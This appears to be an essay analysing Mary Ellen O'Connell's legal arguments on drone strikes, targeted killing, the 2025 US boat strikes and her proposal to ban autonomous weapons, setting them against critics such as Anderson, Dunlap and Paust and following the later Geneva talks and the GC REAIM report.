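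Paust also relies on history. In 1837 British forces entered the United States to destroy the *Caroline*, a ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. The two governments argued about whether the attack was necessary, but agreed that rebels could give a state cause for self-defence. After 11 September, the Security Council and NATO both recognized a right of self-defence against attacks by al-Qaeda. Paust concludes that the United States can act in self-defence inside Pakistan without Pakistan's consent and without proof that Pakistan was responsible for an attack. In his view, states accepted such action in advance when they joined the UN.

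O'Connell relies on the International Court of Justice, particularly its 2005 judgment on Congo and Uganda. Armed groups in Congo had raided Uganda for years. The court held that Congo was not responsible for the raids, even though it had failed to stop them, and that Uganda had broken the law by attacking Congolese territory. The judgment is good authority for her view, but the court expressly left open what a state may do about large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Two judges wrote separately that self-defence against such groups can be lawful.

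O'Connell's position on Afghanistan is hard to reconcile with her account of the Congo case. She told Congress that Afghanistan was responsible for 11 September because the Taliban had supported al-Qaeda. Yet in her account, Congo escaped responsibility because it did not control the armed groups. If control is the test, Afghanistan was responsible only if the Taliban controlled al-Qaeda, and Paust thinks nobody has shown that they did. He therefore considers the 2001 attack on the Taliban harder to justify than the strikes on al-Qaeda, which is close to the reverse of O'Connell's view.

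In his March 2010 speech for the Obama administration, Harold Koh said that the United States could target people without warning both in an armed conflict and in legitimate self-defence. Kenneth Anderson (2010) of American University welcomed the self-defence ground in his testimony to the subcommittee. He could accept most of O'Connell's view of what armed conflict means, because he thought that force need not be either war or police work. In his view, self-defence could justify a strike far from any fighting if the strike was necessary and proportionate and spared civilians where possible.

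He added that the United States had claimed for decades that it could strike terrorists in a country "unable or unwilling" to stop them. O'Connell replied that Mexico complains of criminals bringing weapons across the border from the United States, and that the American authorities have failed to stop them. Nobody in Washington, she argued, would accept that Mexico could therefore fire missiles at hotels in Arizona.

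In *Drones under International Law* (2010), her remarks from a debate with Anderson that October, she pressed the point by observing that al-Qaeda also had members in Germany, Canada and the United States. If the right of self-defence applies wherever they go, it applies in those countries too. Koh and Anderson avoided this conclusion by considering how capable the local government was, but she says international law has no rule allowing force against weak states and not strong ones.

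That reply is less decisive than it looks, because O'Connell herself treats necessity as a condition of self-defence, and a missile is plainly unnecessary where the local police can make an arrest. William Banks, another witness at the hearing, gave this as the reason for treating a suspect in Texas differently from one in Yemen. A state's ability to make arrests can therefore matter without a special rule about weak states. Her better argument is that a powerful government will usually decide for itself which countries are "unable or unwilling", and will seldom have that rule applied to it.

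O'Connell also denied that American practice had changed the law. Every government had reaffirmed the Charter's rules at a UN summit in 2005, so she regarded strikes that departed from them as violations. The dispute continued in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* (2019), which she wrote with the international lawyers Christian Tams and Dire Tladi. Tams argued that the law now permits self-defence against armed groups in some cases. Tladi's view was closer to O'Connell's, but she put more weight on the ban on force being a peremptory norm. He relied on ordinary interpretation of the Charter, so a reader who doubts her natural law theory could still accept his argument.

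### The CIA and the Wittes debate

Some of O'Connell's opponents agreed with her that CIA officers are not in the armed forces and have no combatant's right to kill. Glazier told Congress that other countries could prosecute them. He added that the officers were also war criminals under the theory American prosecutors were using at Guantánamo, which treated fighting without that right as a war crime. Lewis suggested formally bringing the drone crews into the armed forces. Anderson thought that a civilian who joins in a war does not break international law merely by doing so, though he may break local law and becomes a target.

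O'Connell also complained that CIA officers had no training in the law of war. Her own research weakens the contrast with the military, since a former Air Force drone commander told her he had not had a single day of such training in 17 years. Moving the strikes to the Air Force would address her objection to who carries them out, but not her other objections.

Her description of the CIA's role as "a crime" caused her more difficulty. In a debate in New York on 23 October 2010, Benjamin Wittes, a journalist at the Brookings Institution, asked her whether her theory made President Obama a serial killer, since Obama had ordered hundreds of killings that she considered unlawful. Wittes thought that a theory with this consequence must contain a mistake.

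O'Connell at first declined to answer and criticized Wittes for dabbling in a serious subject. She later said that American leaders had been "willing to engage in unlawful killing". In *Is Barack Obama a Serial Killer?*, Wittes (2010) quotes her explanation that she avoided the word "murder" because it belongs to criminal trials, where the accused can make a defence. She did not expect prosecutions and wanted above all to stop future killings.

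Wittes's question shows that her view has serious consequences, but not that it is false. Governments sometimes do terrible things on bad legal advice, and a state can break the law on the use of force without every official involved being guilty of a crime. But Anderson's post on the blog Opinio Juris, *The Mary Ellen O'Connell and Benjamin Wittes Debate on Targeted Killing*, identified a real weakness in her position. O'Connell had accused CIA officers of crimes, and they were following the president's orders. If she meant "crimes" literally, she needed to say who else was guilty, and she preferred to leave that for later.

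### Why drones might make killing easier

O'Connell also argues, in a 2011 article called *Seductive Drones*, that drones tempt governments to use force they would otherwise avoid. Part of her argument concerns the pilots. Her Pakistan study draws on Dave Grossman, an American officer who found that soldiers' resistance to killing weakens with distance, whether physical, cultural or created by a screen. A drone pilot in Nevada has all three kinds of distance, and goes home to her family after work. O'Connell suggests that this helps to explain the high number of deaths, though she acknowledges that drone crews often see more of the destruction than other pilots do, and that seeing it may harm them.

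The other part concerns political leaders, who can order a drone strike without risking a pilot's life. The growing number of strikes in Pakistan is consistent with this but does not prove it. Presidents could already attack without risking pilots, as President Clinton did in 1998 when he fired about 75 cruise missiles at al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. Anderson also pointed out that small drone strikes might sometimes replace a larger war. Choosing between these accounts would require knowing what the United States would have done without drones. O'Connell's legal case does not depend on the answer, since she would object to the same missiles fired from a piloted aircraft.

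### The boats

In September 2025, the United States began attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs from Latin America. O'Connell assessed the first strike, in the Caribbean, under the peacetime right to life.

O'Connell had worked out the reasoning fifteen years earlier, when the United States deployed drones against Somali pirates. In April 2009 Navy snipers had shot three pirates who were holding an American captain hostage, after the officer in charge decided that the captain's life was in immediate danger. She considered the shooting police work by the Navy, and added that nobody could do such work with a missile or a bomb. A crew carrying drugs poses no such immediate threat to life, and a navy can stop the boat and arrest them.

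The Trump administration told Congress in October 2025 that it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. O'Connell's definition of armed conflict requires more than an announcement, and the smugglers were not fighting American forces. Her critics' theories also offer little support for the administration's position. Lewis's theory requires an existing war in which the crews were taking part. Paust's and Anderson's require an armed attack or the threat of one, and smuggling cocaine is hard to describe as either.

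## The proposal to ban autonomous killing

O'Connell began studying autonomous weapons around 2010, as part of her research on drones and targeted killing. In the Brookings Institution's *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2018), a transcript of the Breyer lecture, she recalls finding a 2005 report on the subject by a committee advising the US Navy. The committee wanted the Navy and Marine Corps to "aggressively exploit" vehicles that could operate on their own. Two years later a Pentagon official told reporters that remotely controlled aircraft could not fight other aircraft effectively, and that doing so would require a fully autonomous system.

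O'Connell had already argued that physical distance makes killing easier. In *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014), she treats distance in time as "the critical issue". A drone crew in Nevada is thousands of miles from the people it kills, but it decides to fire only seconds or minutes before they die. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may come days or months earlier, when a programmer finishes the software or a commander launches the machine.

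### A decision near the moment of death

O'Connell proposes that a human being must make the decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". Her main grounds are conscience and accountability.

The law determines when a soldier may kill, but the soldier must still decide whether to. He may spare an enemy he is entitled to shoot, and O'Connell adds that in rare cases conscience may require someone to disobey the law. A machine cannot refuse in this way. She lists conscience, common sense and intuition among the qualities that seem impossible to program.

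Accountability matters because criminal law generally punishes killing only if the killer had a certain state of mind, such as intent. A computer has no such state of mind, and nobody can put it on trial. O'Connell would therefore have humans make the decision to kill even if scientists built a computer that replicated the human conscience.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two specialists in the law of war, replied that humans never really leave the process, because they program the weapon and decide where and when to send it. O'Connell answered that the two men had admitted these decisions might come long before the attack but had not dealt with the consequences. Suppose a commander thinks hard about the facts on Monday and sends a weapon to attack everyone at a guerrilla camp, but by Thursday the fighters have left and refugees have moved in.

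The accountability argument is weaker. Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer who responded to her Breyer lecture, pointed out that under international law a weapon can be lawful even if no individual is open to prosecution. He adds in his account of the event, Duke University's *Autonomous weapons and the law* (2018), that a commander who uses such a weapon unreasonably may be guilty of a crime. If everyone took care and the weapon still killed the wrong people, there may be nobody to prosecute, but often nobody is criminally responsible when an ordinary bomb malfunctions either.

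### Land mines, missiles and Iron Dome

A land mine clearly breaks O'Connell's rule, because soldiers bury it and leave, and it may kill a farmer years later. A 1997 treaty already bans anti-personnel mines, and she hopes a ban on autonomous killing would lead states that haven't joined it to consider themselves bound as well.

Intercontinental ballistic missiles are a less obvious case, since a person chooses the target and orders the launch, and the missiles therefore do not fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. But as O'Connell understands it, nobody can stop a missile in the many minutes before it lands. She suggests that states might have to refit their missiles so that someone could abort the strike. This would be a lot to ask of nuclear powers, partly because an enemy might learn to imitate the abort signal.

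In 2010 O'Connell argued that a person must be able to abort any attack before impact. She soon realized that this rule would affect Israel's Iron Dome, a defensive system that shoots down incoming rockets but can also kill people. Her chapter therefore limits the ban to offensive force and would allow defensive systems more automation, provided they stay on the state's own territory or on the high seas.

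Dunlap called the division between offensive and defensive weapons a "false dichotomy", and asked which kind a policeman's pistol was. O'Connell replied that the law distinguishes a state that attacks unlawfully from one that responds to an attack. That distinction can classify wars, but it does not help much with weapons. A country lawfully defending itself may need to bomb an invader's supply lines, while the invader may use interceptors to protect its airfields. Her territorial limit is more useful, though it might still permit an automatic gun that shoots people as they cross a border.

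O'Connell leaves the time limit to negotiation. She writes that the gap between the use of force and the death should be short, then suggests requiring more time for an attack on a single enemy soldier than for one on a squadron of attack drones. That suggestion seems to concern a separate matter, the time to think before deciding. A treaty would need to cover both, because an operator with two seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer would be deciding near the moment of death but without much use of conscience.

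Her later work addresses the problem of operators who must decide in a hurry by adopting four conditions from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. Whoever is in control must understand the full context of the particular attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, be able to call the attack off, and have enough time to deliberate, though how much time is enough remains an open question.

### Why a treaty

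O'Connell wanted states to negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons before they owned any, since states are more willing to give up weapons they do not yet have. A Pentagon lawyer, Richard Jackson, had said that nobody could write a treaty on technology that was not in use. She answered by citing the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 before any army used them. Her other example, human cloning, is weaker because the UN text she cites is a nonbinding declaration calling on states to prohibit it.

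At Brookings, Dunlap used the laser protocol to make the opposite point. The protocol forbids weapons designed to blind soldiers, but armies may still use weapons that burn them to death. Its supporters had argued that blindness ruins a life, but researchers at Duke were now developing bionic eyes. Dunlap thought that banning a technology freezes the law at one moment, and preferred to apply the existing law of war to new technologies.

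Kenneth Anderson, O'Connell's opponent in the drone debates, and Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School also wanted to regulate autonomous weapons without banning them. They expected that in war, as in medicine, machines would make more accurate decisions than people, so they thought a ban could lead to more deaths.

Compliance with a ban would also be hard to verify. O'Connell acknowledges that the ban would apply to a weapon's software, which is much less tangible than a land mine, but she trusts that people's growing familiarity with computers will help. An inspector could count missiles, but two drones that look identical might differ only in their software. By 2025 Russia had a drone, the V2U, that could attack after losing contact with its operator, so it might comply with her rule at the start of a flight and break it later.

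O'Connell thought negotiations would be worthwhile even if they failed, because they could help create a rule of customary law. Her model was the campaign against land mines, which combined press coverage of injured civilians with famous supporters such as Princess Diana. But she conceded that conditions in 2013 were unfavourable, since states were buying drones and developing robots.

### Weapons that learn

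By 2023, when she published *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell was putting more emphasis on unpredictability. She begins by distinguishing a drone programmed to strike a particular target from a weapon that can choose targets nobody knew about when it was launched. She calls the software that makes these choices a "black box", whose decisions even its programmers cannot foresee. At present, she writes, the best way to learn how it chooses is to watch whom it kills. Programmers can limit where and when the weapon attacks, but what it learns later may override those limits.

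O'Connell concludes that the weapon might start an armed conflict illegally. She also concludes that it might kill indiscriminately, which is a ground for banning a weapon under the UN convention on conventional weapons.

She gives the example of a weapon programmed to attack members of ISIS. Iran's government calls its protesters terrorists, watches them, detains them without fair trials, and tortures and executes them. Much of the data that might identify an ISIS member could therefore also fit a protester in Iran, and the weapon might "learn" to attack the protesters.

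The example depends on the weapon continuing to learn after launch. Developers can instead train the software, freeze it and test that version before anyone uses it. Such a weapon could not learn to attack a new kind of target during a mission. It could still mistake a protester for an ISIS fighter, since frozen software can be just as hard to understand and no test covers every situation. But testers could estimate how often this happens, and a commander could keep the weapon away from places where protesters are likely to be.

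The same applies to starting a war. A weapon with fixed software, a fixed area and an hour's fuel is unlikely to stray into a country at peace. But it could misidentify a patrol on a tense border and fire first, so this part of her argument still holds in a narrower form.

Her conclusion about indiscriminate killing also goes further than the law does. Humanitarian law treats a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects. The possibility that it will kill the wrong people is not enough, or most weapons would be illegal. But her opponents largely agree with her about weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable. Dunlap said an army could not field a weapon it could not rely on to operate lawfully. Unlike her, he believed engineers could build legal limits into learning software and test it until a commander had good reason to trust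 it.

### Conscience and dignity

O'Connell writes that even if engineers solved the black box problem, which makes autonomous weapons unpredictable, the weapons would still be unacceptable because they lack a human conscience.

The proposal puts O'Connell at odds with people who think machines will obey the law better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in work funded by the US Army's research office, argued that software could take account of proportionality, recognize surrender and allow for uncertainty. O'Connell concedes that computers may well become able to do the work of experienced battlefield lawyers, noting that experts once doubted a computer could beat a person at chess.

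The US government told the UN talks that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties and that states should encourage such innovation. O'Connell replies, as she does to the diplomats in Geneva, that the right to use force comes first. Her reply is fair if a government wants to use the weapons outside a lawful war, but it does not address their use in a lawful one. Dunlap went further than the government. He said that commanders must choose the means of attack that best protect civilians, and that one day this may make it illegal not to use an autonomous weapon. He also doubted that soldiers deliberate much in combat. He shows his students a film of an American in Afghanistan who is under fire and shoots back at a general area.

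O'Connell bases her case against autonomous killing in lawful wars on human dignity. She compares such killing to a slaughterhouse where robots kill the cattle and nobody's conscience is engaged in each death. In her view, respect for human beings requires a person to be present at the decision to kill them. A machine might imitate compassion but could not feel it. She holds that even a badly disturbed person who makes the wrong choice shows the victim more respect than a machine would.

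This argument does not depend on how well the machine performs, so better technology cannot defeat it. A serious objection is that O'Connell's rule would forbid an autonomous weapon even if it killed half as many civilians as human soldiers would, and the additional people the soldiers killed would have dignity too. Victims also probably would not see the difference, since someone killed by an artillery shell has no more chance to appeal to the gunner than to a robot. Her best reply is that the gunner knows he is killing people and can stop, but this is easier to accept if the gunner and the machine would kill the same number.

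### From a new rule to an existing one

O'Connell's view of the law changed between the two works. In 2014 she wrote that existing law supported a ban, but only by "inference and analogy". The central rule, against removing humans too far from the decision to kill, would be new. By 2023 she held that natural law already forbade autonomous weapons. She no longer considered a treaty necessary, though she thought it could educate engineers and the people who buy their inventions.

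Her reading of American policy changed too. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2014 she cited it as a sign that states were moving towards her rule. In 2023 she interpreted the same phrase as an attempt to weaken commanders' duty of oversight, because it requires only broad human involvement rather than direct control.

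The Breyer lecture, in April 2018, came between the two positions. In it, O'Connell accepted that the rules states had made for themselves did not necessarily restrict autonomous weapons. She turned to the Martens Clause, a provision in treaties since 1899 that invokes "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", and treated it as natural law. A treaty binds only its parties, but she thought Chinese researchers would hear of a moral rule from colleagues abroad even if China signed nothing.

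She also said that natural law needed "the emergence of a global trend in favor of the principle" to be binding, and that such a trend had emerged. This is hard to reconcile with her view that natural law does not depend on what states do or accept, because if it needs a trend, it begins to look like customary law.

The later position also makes the open questions in her 2014 chapter more urgent. She could leave the time limit and the exception for Iron Dome to negotiators while the rule was only a proposal. If the weapons are already illegal, a commander needs to know now whether an air defence battery may fire on a piloted bomber without an operator's approval. There is no obvious answer in natural law. Someone who shares her belief in an unchanging right to life could even cite that right to argue for whichever weapon kills fewer people.

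### Geneva and the Global Commission

The UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Human Rights Watch, which supports a ban, dates the international debate to 2013. States held three informal meetings of experts before beginning formal talks in 2017. In the Breyer lecture, O'Connell predicted that the November 2018 meeting would produce a new protocol limiting the weapons or at least a declaration on human control. No protocol followed, and the principles that states adopted in 2019 were not binding. Five years after her lecture, she blamed China, Russia and the United States for preventing a ban.

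She had meanwhile joined the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch government launched in 2023. Its eighteen members included Jeroen van den Hoven, the Dutch ethicist who had discussed her Brookings lecture with Dunlap, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also wants a ban.

*Responsible by Design* (2025), the final report of the GC REAIM commission, makes five core recommendations, none of which is a ban on autonomous weapons. The only binding commitment among them is that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The others concern legal and ethical principles, national policies, a permanent international dialogue and a network of experts. The commissioners also accepted that the need for human oversight during an operation varies with the task, a much looser standard than O'Connell's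 requirement of a near-time human decision.

Her influence is easier to see in the commission's treatment of the law on resort to force. The commissioners wrote that this law applies fully to military AI and that the ban on force is a peremptory norm, citing her article on drones. They also cited her 2023 essay for the point that a new technology's legality depends on whether its user can comply with the law, though that is closer to Dunlap's position than to the essay's. O'Connell helped lead one of the commission's working groups but was not on its drafting committee, and the commissioners took joint responsibility for the conclusions. Her signing of this compromise does not show that she had given up on a ban.

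In January 2023 the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, which kept the phrase about appropriate human judgment and still allowed autonomous weapons. In May 2025 the Geneva group was still revising a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgment & control". A 2026 summit text published by Spain's Foreign Ministry described the group's work as ongoing.
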